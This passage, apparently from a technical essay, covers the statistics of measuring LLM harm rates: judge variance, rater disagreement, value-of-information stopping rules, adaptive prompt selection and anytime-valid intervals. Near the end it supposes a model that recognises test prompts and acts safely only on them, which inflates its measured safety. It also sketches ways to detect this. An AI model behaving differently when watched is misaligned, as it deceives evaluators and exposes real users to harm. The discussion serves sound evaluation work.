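An evaluator without human labels can still measure how much her result depends on the judge. Messing (2026) did this for a safety test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The test used 141 responses from four commercial models to 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Three model judges labelled the responses repeatedly, using five wordings of the judging instructions and varying temperatures. About 94% of the labels were "safe".

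Messing then estimated how much each feature of the test contributed to the variance of the average score, an approach called total evaluation error:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction between judge and response | 16.7% |
| Interaction between judge and wording | 12.4% |
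| Each other source | below 5% |

The choice of judge matters because some judges flag more responses than others. The interaction between judge and response covers cases where a judge rates a particular response more harshly than its general strictness would predict. Together, the three terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance. Their share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was dropped, so it was not high because of a single unusual judge.

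Repeated labelling and the wording of the instructions on its own each contributed less than 0.5%. Noise from repetition was large for individual responses, with a variance ranging from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, but it mostly cancelled out in the average over so many labels.

Differences between judges do not cancel in this way. If $N$ is the number of responses and $M$ the number of judges, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

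$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}.$$

The usual interval leaves out the middle term, which does not depend on $N$. Suppose the true rate is 3% and judges' rates typically differ from it by one percentage point in either direction. An evaluator picks one judge and calculates a 95% interval from its labels. The interval contains the true rate about 91% of the time with 100 responses, 65% with 1,000, and 26% with 10,000. Coverage falls because more responses narrow the interval around the judge's rate, which is usually not the true rate.

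Messing observed the same effect in 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage of the average over all three judges and five wordings with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. The test therefore measured agreement with the panel rather than with people.

Using several judges is more cost-effective than asking one judge repeatedly. On the 141 safety responses, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and labelling everything eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

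The exact shares are uncertain because three judges are too few to show how much judges vary in general, and the 141 responses share 36 prompts, so they are less independent than the analysis assumes. The shares also depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If she only wants the average verdict of these three judges, the variance due to judge choice is not an error, and Messing's intervals are wider than necessary. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

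A more serious limit is that the method measures agreement between judges rather than their accuracy. Three judges trained on similar data may all miss the same coded threat. The variance between them would then be zero, but their average would be wrong. Only outside evidence, such as human labels, would reveal the error.

### Harms that people disagree about

Most of the variance in Messing's safety data came from the 6% of cases that were borderline, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Human labels may not settle such cases, because people can disagree about them too. Lee and colleagues assume that human labelers don't disagree, or that a protocol agreed in advance has resolved their disagreements. The other corrections also need a single true label for each response.

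Having many raters label each response reveals disagreement that a single label hides. Suppose 30 raters each label the same 1,000 responses. All 30 call 20 of the responses harmful, they split evenly on another 40, and none of them call the remaining 940 harmful. The harm rate is 2% if a response counts as harmful only when all raters say so, and 6% if ten raters are enough. It is 4% if each response is weighted by the share of raters who call it harmful. Labeling more responses would not make these figures converge, because they measure different quantities.

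One way to handle the disagreement is to model it as variability. Each response $y$ has a probability $q(y)$ that a randomly chosen person would call it harmful, and the harm rate is the average of $q(y)$, which is 4% here. This method uses every label and keeps the difference between a 15–15 split and a unanimous verdict, which a majority vote would discard. It also estimates how often a randomly chosen user would object to a response. In that forecast, the choice of user is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, like the choice of prompt.

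The other approach is to report a separate rate for each definition or group. Suppose half the raters object to all 40 contested responses and the other half object to none. The harm rate is then 6% for one half and 2% for the other, and the overall rate of 4% is wrong for both. If instead every rater is as likely to object as not to each of the 40, both halves have a rate of about 4% and separating them adds nothing. The counts for each response are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can only distinguish them by recording who gave each label and checking whether the same people object each time.

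A small panel can hide this kind of division. If she draws three raters at random from two equally large groups, there is a 25% chance that all three belong to the same group. They would agree on every response, and she would report either 2% or 6% with no sign that other raters might disagree. Labeling more responses would not help, for the same reason it does not help with a single judge.

*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) combines the two approaches. It models harm scores as a mixture of several patterns, whose weights can differ between stakeholder groups such as moderators, developers or users. It reports a rate for each group and a disagreement index, which is the variance of those rates. For two equally weighted groups with rates of 2% and 6%, the index is 0.02² = 0.0004, because each rate is two percentage points from the mean.

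The index can be hard to interpret because Long's stakeholders may differ in their prompts and model settings as well as in their views about harm. Two groups with identical views could have different rates because one asks about more dangerous subjects. Long's raters are also simulated, with biases based on public datasets. Long presents the simulation as a way to find contentious cases before consulting real people, and it provides no evidence about how much real groups disagree.

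Messing offers some evidence that model judges could help with that search. In a study of political propaganda with nine human annotators, variation across the judging process predicted errors relative to the human consensus. But a consensus label does not show whether the vote was nine to nothing or five to four, so some of those errors may have been cases on which the annotators disagreed.

Separate rates also have drawbacks. Each group needs enough raters, people within a group will still disagree, and an evaluator who tries enough groupings will find some differences by chance. She can reduce the risk of such chance findings by choosing the definitions before she sees the labels. It seems best to report separate rates where people are applying different definitions, and to treat disagreement within each definition as variability. Anthropic chose a strict definition of harm when it graded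 procedural detail about drugs, as mentioned in the first section, and a looser one would have given a lower harm rate for the same responses.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the definition. A judge that flags exactly the 60 responses that anyone objected to makes no false alarms under the broad definition, but under the narrow one it wrongly flags 40 of 980 harmless responses, a specificity of 95.9%. An evaluator therefore has to choose a definition before asking people to check the judge's labels.

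## Deciding whether to test more, and what to test

Evaluators test a model to inform a decision about it, so another round of testing is worthwhile only if it might change that decision. Wide uncertainty about the harm rate is therefore not a sufficient reason to continue. Decision theorists measure the value of evidence by comparing how well the decision-maker expects to do with it and without it. That value depends on the stakes as well as on the posterior.

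### What the true rate would be worth

Suppose a company must either release a model or hold it back. It expects a million responses in deployment, earns 20 cents on each and loses 10 dollars on each harmful one. If the harm rate is $\theta$, the loss from releasing is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (10\,\theta - 0.20) = L\,(\theta - 0.02), \qquad L = 10 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Holding the model back costs nothing, so releasing it is worthwhile if the rate is below 2%. Every percentage point above that costs 100,000 dollars. Because the loss is proportional to the distance from 2%, the company needs only its posterior mean, $m$, to decide, and should release if $m$ is below 2%.

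The expected value of perfect information is the most it should pay to learn $\theta$ exactly before deciding. If it would release on present evidence, the truth helps only when the rate turns out to be above 2%, because only then would the company change its mind. In that case it saves $L(\theta-0.02)$, so

$$\text{EVPI} = L\,E[\max(\theta-0.02,\;0)].$$

If the company would hold the model back on present evidence, the same formula applies with $0.02-\theta$ in place of $\theta-0.02$. The result is the expected reduction in uncertainty that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines for any decision, here measured in dollars for an observation that reveals the rate.

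Take the evaluator from earlier who found no harm in 98 responses and whose belief is Beta(1, 99). The probability that the rate exceeds some value $t$ is $(1-t)^{99}$, and adding up these probabilities above 2% gives the expected excess:

$$\text{EVPI} = L\int_{0.02}^{1}(1-t)^{99}\,dt = L\,\frac{0.98^{100}}{100} \approx 0.00133\,L,$$

or about 13,300 dollars. For the evaluator with 9 harmful responses in 998, whose belief is Beta(10, 990), the same calculation gives about 0.0000076$L$, or 76 dollars. That is over a hundred times less, although both give the next response a 1% chance of being harmful. The evaluator with 998 labels thinks a rate above 2% much less likely (0.5% against 13.5%). She also expects a smaller excess if the rate is above 2%, about 0.16 percentage points on average against almost a full point.

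### What a hundred labels would be worth

No test reveals the rate exactly. The expected value of sample information is what a particular test should be worth before anyone has seen its results. For $n$ labels, each on a new prompt, the evaluator works it out in three steps:

1. For each possible number $h$ of harmful responses, she calculates what her new mean would be, $(a+h)/(s+n)$, where $s=a+b$ as before.
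2. If the new mean would be above 2%, she would hold the model back, and the test would have saved her $L$ times the excess. Otherwise it would have changed nothing.
3. She multiplies each saving by the probability she now gives to that $h$, and adds the results.

In symbols,

$$\text{EVSI}(n) = L\sum_{h=0}^{n} P(h)\,\max\!\left(\frac{a+h}{s+n}-0.02,\;0\right), \qquad P(h)=\binom{n}{h}\frac{B(a+h,\;b+n-h)}{B(a,b)},$$

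where $B$ is the beta function, which spreadsheets can compute from gamma functions. For the evaluator with 98 harmless labels and a further test of 100, the new mean would be $(1+h)/200$:

| Harmful responses in the next 100 | Probability | New mean | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 93.8% | 2% or less | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.00016$L$ |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.00016$L$ |
| 6 | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.00011$L$ |
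| 7 or more | 0.7% | 4% or more | 0.00018$L$ |

The total is about 0.00061$L$, or 6,060 dollars, a little under half the value of perfect information. All of this value comes from the 6% chance that the test will change the decision.

The evaluator with 998 labels would change her mind only if at least 13 of the next 100 responses were harmful. Given her current beliefs, the chance of that is about one in 300 million, so the test is worth practically nothing to her.

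### A price per label and a rule for stopping

Dividing the value of a test by its size gives the most she should pay per label. For the belief Beta(1, 99) the figures are:

| Further labels | Value of the test, in dollars | Value per label, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 610 | 61 |
| 30 | 2,760 | 92 |
| 100 | 6,060 | 61 |
| 300 | 9,780 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 |

A single label is worth nothing, because even a harmful response would raise the mean only to 2/101, or 1.98%, and she would still release the model. An evaluator who stops testing when the next label is worth less than it costs would therefore stop immediately, even though a test of 100 labels would be worth thousands of dollars.

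A better rule is to stop testing when no plan for further testing, of any size, is worth more than it costs. If each label costs $5, the best single batch here is about 450 labels, which would cost $2,250 and be worth about $10,800. After seeing the results, she updates her belief and repeats the calculation. She can also plan to check the results partway through, which may reduce the cost.

An evaluator can stop testing once perfect information is worth less to her than the cheapest test that could realistically change her mind, because no test is worth more than perfect information. The evaluator with 998 labels can stop. Perfect information is worth 76 dollars to her, which would buy 15 labels, and at least 11 of them would have to be harmful to push her mean above 2%.

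$L$ is usually the weakest part of the calculation, because few companies can say what a harmful response costs them. But a rough figure is often good enough, because the value of perfect information varies by factors of a hundred or more across these examples.

### Wide uncertainty that doesn't matter and narrow uncertainty that does

Suppose an evaluator starts from a flat prior, tests a new model on eight prompts and finds two harmful responses. Her posterior for the harm rate is Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points, about 14 times as large as after 98 harmless labels. But perfect information about the rate is worth only about 31 dollars to her, because the rate is almost certainly above 2%. She should stop testing and hold the model back, since she would make the same decision whether the rate was 10% or 50%.

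An evaluator who always collected the labels most informative about the rate would keep testing this model. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a similar concern about BALD, a popular score for choosing which data to collect next. They interpret BALD as a rough measure of how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, which makes it useful but not the best choice for someone who cares about a particular prediction.

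More testing is equally pointless when the rate is well known and too high. If 400 of 10,000 responses were harmful, the rate is close to 4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The remedy is to change the model, its settings or the filters around it. Lowering the rate to 1% would turn a model the company cannot profitably release into one worth 0.01$L$, or 100,000 dollars. The changed model would then need its own test.

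Testing is worth most when the estimated rate is close to the threshold. If 19 of 998 responses were harmful, a flat prior gives Beta(20, 980), whose mean is 2%, the same as the threshold. Perfect information is then worth about 0.00176$L$, or 17,600 dollars. That is a third more than after 98 harmless labels, even though there is ten times as much evidence. It is also about 230 times as much as after 9 harmful responses in 998. Another 1,000 labels would be worth roughly 12,500 dollars.

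Perfect information becomes less valuable as labels accumulate. If the mean were still at 2% after 10,000 labels, perfect information would be worth only about 5,600 dollars, because the rate would be so close to 2% that choosing wrongly between releasing the model and holding it back would cost little.

### Deciding on the mean or on an upper bound

A safety policy may instead require evidence that the rate is below a limit. For example, the company might release a model only if there is at most a 5% chance that its harm rate exceeds 2%. After 98 harmless labels the chance is 13.5%, so the model fails, even though the mean estimate of its rate is only 1%. If all further labels are harmless, the model will pass after 50 more.

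This can force the company to run tests that it would not choose if it decided on the mean alone. Suppose it plans a pilot with 10,000 responses instead of a million, so that $L$ is 100,000 dollars. Perfect information is now worth 133 dollars, and any batch of labels is worth less than one dollar per label. If labels cost 5 dollars each, a company deciding on the mean would release the pilot without more testing, but under the upper-bound policy it would first have to spend at least 250 dollars on labels.

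The difference is largest for models just under the limit. A model with a true rate of 1.9% would need a test of roughly 50,000 labels to have an even chance of passing. At 5 dollars a label, the test would cost 250,000 dollars, but having a rate of 1.9% instead of 2% is worth only 10,000 dollars over the full deployment. A model can also satisfy the policy when a company deciding on the mean would still want to test. The model with 9 harmful responses in 998 passes easily, but with $L$ at 100 billion dollars, perfect information about it would be worth 764,000 dollars.

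The upper-bound policy also follows from a loss function, though a different one. Suppose releasing the model brings a benefit $G$, and exceeding the limit brings a fixed penalty $K$, such as the loss of a licence, however large the excess. The company should then release if

$$K\,P(\theta > 0.02) < G,$$

and a cut-off of 5% means that the penalty is 20 times the benefit. The mean is the better guide when costs accumulate one response at a time. An upper bound makes more sense when exceeding the limit is itself the failure, or when a regulator has to check the decision without accepting the company's estimate of $L$.

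### New prompts, repeated responses or human labels

If more testing is worthwhile, the evaluator has to choose what to buy. The error in her estimate has several sources, and each purchase reduces only some of them. Take the earlier test of 100 prompts with ten responses each, a harm rate of 2% and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The judge from the previous section labelled the responses (90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, estimated from 50 harmful and 200 harmless responses), and its errors are random. The standard error of the corrected rate has these components, in percentage points:

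- Choice of prompts: 0.44
- Chance in the responses and in the judge's labels: 0.67
- Uncertainty about the judge's specificity: 1.10
- Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity: 0.10

Adding their squares gives a total standard error of 1.37 points. Here is what she could do about it:

| Purchase | Standard error afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ten more responses to each of the 100 prompts | 1.28 |
| 100 new prompts with ten responses each | 1.24 |
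| Human labels on 200 more harmless responses | 1.12 |

The 200 human labels would help more than 1,000 new responses would, because the judge's specificity is the largest source of error. If the judge were near-perfect, new prompts would help most, with the number of responses per prompt set by the earlier formula.

The best choice also depends on which harm rate she wants to estimate. If she only wants the rate on these 100 prompts, testing new ones won't help. To estimate the rate of a rare harm on a single prompt, she needs many more responses to that prompt, or importance sampling. If the remaining doubt is about a kind of prompt she hasn't tested, none of the options in the table will help.

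### Choosing the next prompt as results arrive

So far, each prompt has received the same number of responses. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026) instead presents a method for choosing the next prompt based on earlier results. Each prompt in a fixed set has its own pass rate $q_m$, with its own beta posterior. On a safety test, a response passes if the model refuses the harmful request.

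From these separate posteriors they calculate summaries of the whole set. Besides the average pass rate, they look at the pass rate of the worst prompt and at the number of prompts with a pass rate above a threshold $\nu$. If $\gamma_m$ is the posterior probability that prompt $m$ is above the threshold, the expected number and its variance are

$$E[W] = \sum_m \gamma_m, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(W) = \sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m).$$

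A prompt contributes most to the variance when it is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. Before each new response, the method calculates how much a response to each prompt should reduce the variance:

$$\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m) - \Bigl[\hat q_m\,\gamma_m^{+}(1-\gamma_m^{+}) + (1-\hat q_m)\,\gamma_m^{-}(1-\gamma_m^{-})\Bigr].$$

Here $\gamma_m^{+}$ and $\gamma_m^{-}$ are the values $\gamma_m$ would take after a pass and after a failure, and $\hat q_m$ is a guess at the pass rate. The method sends the prompt with the largest expected reduction, labels the response, updates that prompt's posterior and repeats. The greedy version uses the posterior mean as $\hat q_m$ and did slightly better than Thompson sampling, which draws $\hat q_m$ at random from the posterior and so explores more widely.

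Suppose the threshold is 90% and each prompt starts with a flat prior. A prompt that has passed five times in ten has only a 0.03% chance of being above the threshold, so the method does not send it again. One that has passed all ten times has a 69% chance and is worth sending again.

Kher and colleagues tested the greedy method on responses they had generated and labelled in advance. They compared it with a round-robin test, which sends every prompt equally often, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With a threshold of 90%, the greedy method needed 43–44% fewer responses than the round-robin test on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. These benchmarks were ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and GAIA, which asks questions that require searching the web. On MT-Bench, where a judge compared the answers of two models, the greedy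 method needed less than half as many responses as the round-robin test.

The safety benchmark was JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini. At a refusal threshold of 95% the method saved nothing. At thresholds from 50% to 80% it saved between 54% and 84%. (At 90% it never reached and held the accuracy of the full round-robin test.)

The threshold matters because the model refused nearly everything. The observed refusal rate was above 95% for 95 of the 100 prompts. Starting from a flat prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it is above 80%. Both counts are lower with the prior that Kher and colleagues used, but the contrast remains. With the 95% threshold, nearly every prompt therefore needs dozens of responses, so choosing which prompts to test more gains little. With the 80% threshold,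 most prompts are settled after a dozen or so responses, and the rest of the budget can go to the few that the model sometimes answers.

Developers of well-behaved models usually care about high thresholds, where this method helps least, but its other summaries may be more useful to them. On JailbreakBench, the posterior gave a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. Such a failure would barely change an average over 100 prompts.

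The savings also depend on how one measures accuracy. Kher and colleagues measure error against the posterior after all the stored responses, so a saving means that the method reaches its own final estimate sooner. By this standard, after an average of ten responses per prompt, the round-robin test had three times the greedy method's error on ALFWorld and 3.4 times on GAIA. When they used the raw pass rates as the truth instead, the ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11. As they point out, raw rates from 20 stored responses per prompt are noisy too, but that still leaves the size of the real advantage uncertain.

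An evaluator who collects responses in this way should average the per-prompt rates rather than pool the labels. The method sends some prompts far more often than others, so pooling would give those prompts too much weight. The result describes only the prompts in the set, since Kher and colleagues treat them as fixed and leave generalisation to new prompts for future work.

The method can also compare two models. If prompts were chosen separately for each model, part of any measured difference between the models would come from that choice, so Kher and colleagues pick the prompt that helps most with both models together and send it to both. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 responses from each model, this identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for the round-robin test. Choosing prompts separately identified it in 92%, but almost always gave the models different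 numbers of responses on some prompts.

### Borrowing from earlier models

Two other methods from 2026 use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new one. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) groups questions together if each earlier model scored the same on all of them. It assumes that the new model will do about equally well on groups with similar patterns of earlier scores, and chooses each question based on how much it should reduce uncertainty about the score on the full benchmark. It stops when the estimate has stayed nearly constant over recent questions and its 95% interval is narrower than a width the user chose.

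Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also predict the new model's answers from earlier results, but want an interval that remains valid even if the predictions are wrong. Part of their analysis leads to a rule of thumb from earlier work on reducing variance, which is to sample each question in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. The same rule, with $p$ as the prompt's harm rate, suits an evaluator who wants to estimate the average harm rate on a fixed set of prompts and can run each one repeatedly. A prompt with a harm rate of 50% should get about five times as many responses as one with a rate of 1%.

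The two papers differ on whether selecting questions by a rule is better than selecting them at random. In simulated tests with 500 questions, Hsu and Shekhar found that random selection was often as good as their more elaborate rules, and sometimes better. Cordero Encinar and colleagues report clear gains over random selection. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, their error score was 13.1, compared with 17.1 for the same method with randomly selected questions and 27.8 for the plain average of a random sample. The gain was smaller, but still present, when the new models were much better than all the earlier ones.

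The disagreement is partly about what each method guarantees. Hsu and Shekhar have to protect their interval against wrong predictions. If a rule seldom picks a question, its answer must get a large weight when it is picked, and the interval has to be wide enough to allow for that. Cordero Encinar and colleagues avoid this extra width by relying on their statistical model, but their interval can be too narrow if the new language model behaves unlike the old ones.

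The MMLU-Pro figures also come from scoring each model by the probability it gave to the right answer. When answers on the same benchmark were scored only as right or wrong, too many questions had identical records, and the method reverted to random selection. Harm tests could easily have the same problem, because recent models refuse most harmful requests and many prompts would therefore have identical records.

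Neither method measures how a model's responses to one prompt vary. Cordero Encinar and colleagues treat each score as fixed, so their estimate has no uncertainty left once the model has answered every question once. Kher and colleagues point out this difference from their own approach. A rule to stop at a chosen interval width also doesn't depend on the decision the estimate is meant to inform, so an evaluator could pay for a very precise estimate of a harm rate that is obviously too high.

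### Stopping when the results look good

With any method that checks the results as they arrive, the evaluator needs to know when she may stop. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable if she fixes the number of labels in advance, but Hsu and Shekhar explain that the guarantee can fail if she lets the results determine when to stop.

Suppose a model's harm rate is exactly 2%, and an evaluator releases it as soon as her 95% upper bound falls below 2%. With a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, this happens after 149 labels if none is harmful, 236 if one is, 313 if two are, and 386 if three are. If she checked only once, at any one of these sizes, the chance of wrongly releasing the model would be just under 5%. But if she checks after every label, the chance that she has wrongly released it by the 386th label is 10.7%, and this chance rises the longer she is prepared to continue.

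A Bayesian evaluator can check the results whenever she likes without changing her calculation, because her posterior depends on how many harmful and harmless labels she has seen, not on why she stopped. If the harm rates of the models she tests follow her prior, and she passes each model as soon as she is 95% sure that its rate is below 2%, no more than 5% of the models she passes will have rates above that limit.

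This guarantee is an average over models and depends on the prior, so it does not protect her against a particular model whose rate is exactly 2%. If she starts from a flat prior and checks after every label, she would pass that model within 385 labels about 11% of the time, a similar rate to that of the evaluator who uses the ordinary interval.

An anytime-valid interval, also called a confidence sequence, gives the stronger protection. If $C_t$ is the interval after $t$ labels, then whatever the true rate,

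$$P(\text{the rate is ever outside } C_t) \le 5\%.$$

One way to build such an interval is to imagine a separate gambler betting against each possible rate. Take the gambler who bets that the rate is below 2%. He starts with one dollar, and his money grows by 1% after each harmless response and falls by 49% after each harmful one. If the rate is 2%, this is a fair game, since $0.98 \times 1.01 + 0.02 \times 0.51 = 1$, and if the rate is higher, he loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, his chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. If he reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator can rule out rates of 2% and above, however often she has checked.

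This freedom makes the test longer. The gambler needs 302 harmless responses in a row to reach 20 dollars, compared with 149 for a test of fixed size, and he needs about 68 more for each harmful response. A gambler who made larger bets could reach 20 dollars in 149 responses, but a single harmful response would leave him with nothing.

Hsu and Shekhar build their intervals by this method and a related one that uses likelihood ratios. Their software checks only a grid of possible rates, and they warn that this shortcut is not guaranteed to give a valid interval. For a release decision within a company, Bayesian updating with a defensible prior is usually enough. An anytime-valid interval is more suitable when the evaluator has to convince someone who does not share her prior and suspects that she stopped testing at a convenient moment.

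### What more of the same test cannot reveal

All these calculations assume that the deployed model will receive prompts like those in the test and respond to them in the same way. If this is false, as in Young's example of an untested language, adding labels to the same test will not help.

Suppose the evaluator with 998 labels discovers that 5% of real requests are in a language she never tested. She is nearly certain of a 1% rate on the rest. If the rate in the new language is $r$, the overall rate is

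$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05\,r,$$

which could be anything from 0.95% to 5.95%. It stays below 2% as long as $r$ is below 21%. If she knows nothing about the new language and starts from a flat prior, perfect information about $r$ is worth about 0.0011$L$, or 11,000 dollars. Perfect information about the requests she had already tested was worth 76.

She does not need a large test to get most of that value. Twenty labels in the new language are worth about 9,200 dollars, or 460 each, because she only has to find out whether the rate is above or below 21%. A flat prior probably overstates her uncertainty, since a model that refuses in one language will often refuse in another. Even so, a few labels in the new language can be worth more than thousands more of the kind she already has.

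Updating the model has a similar effect, because the evaluator has to decide how much her old labels still count. If she gives all her earlier evidence a tenth of its previous weight, her belief goes from Beta(10, 990) back to Beta(1, 99). The mean is still 1%, but the value of perfect information rises from $76 to $13,300. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement, but it should be smaller for a small update than for a new round of training. She can check her choice fairly cheaply by sending some of the old prompts to both versions.

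The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.2% of the prompts it takes for tests and 4% of all others, and it recognises three quarters of the test prompts. The measured rate will be 1.15%. With 10,000 labels, the evaluator's interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.4%, and she would confidently release a model that responds harmfully to 4% of real users' prompts.

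She could make the test harder to recognise by copying prompts from real traffic, and see whether the rate goes up. If the model writes out its reasoning, she could compare responses that mention a test with those that don't. But the prompts that are easiest to recognise as tests may also be the most blatant requests, which a model would be more likely to refuse anyway.

Labelling a random sample of real responses avoids this difficulty. In a sample of 200, she should expect eight harmful responses if the rate is 4%, or two or three if the test was right. The sample would also include the languages she had overlooked and come from the current version of the model. But she can collect it only after the model is in use, when some of the harm has already happened. A pilot of 10,000 responses limits that harm to a hundredth of what a full release would cause, and lets her label responses to real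 users before the company has to decide about the other 990,000.
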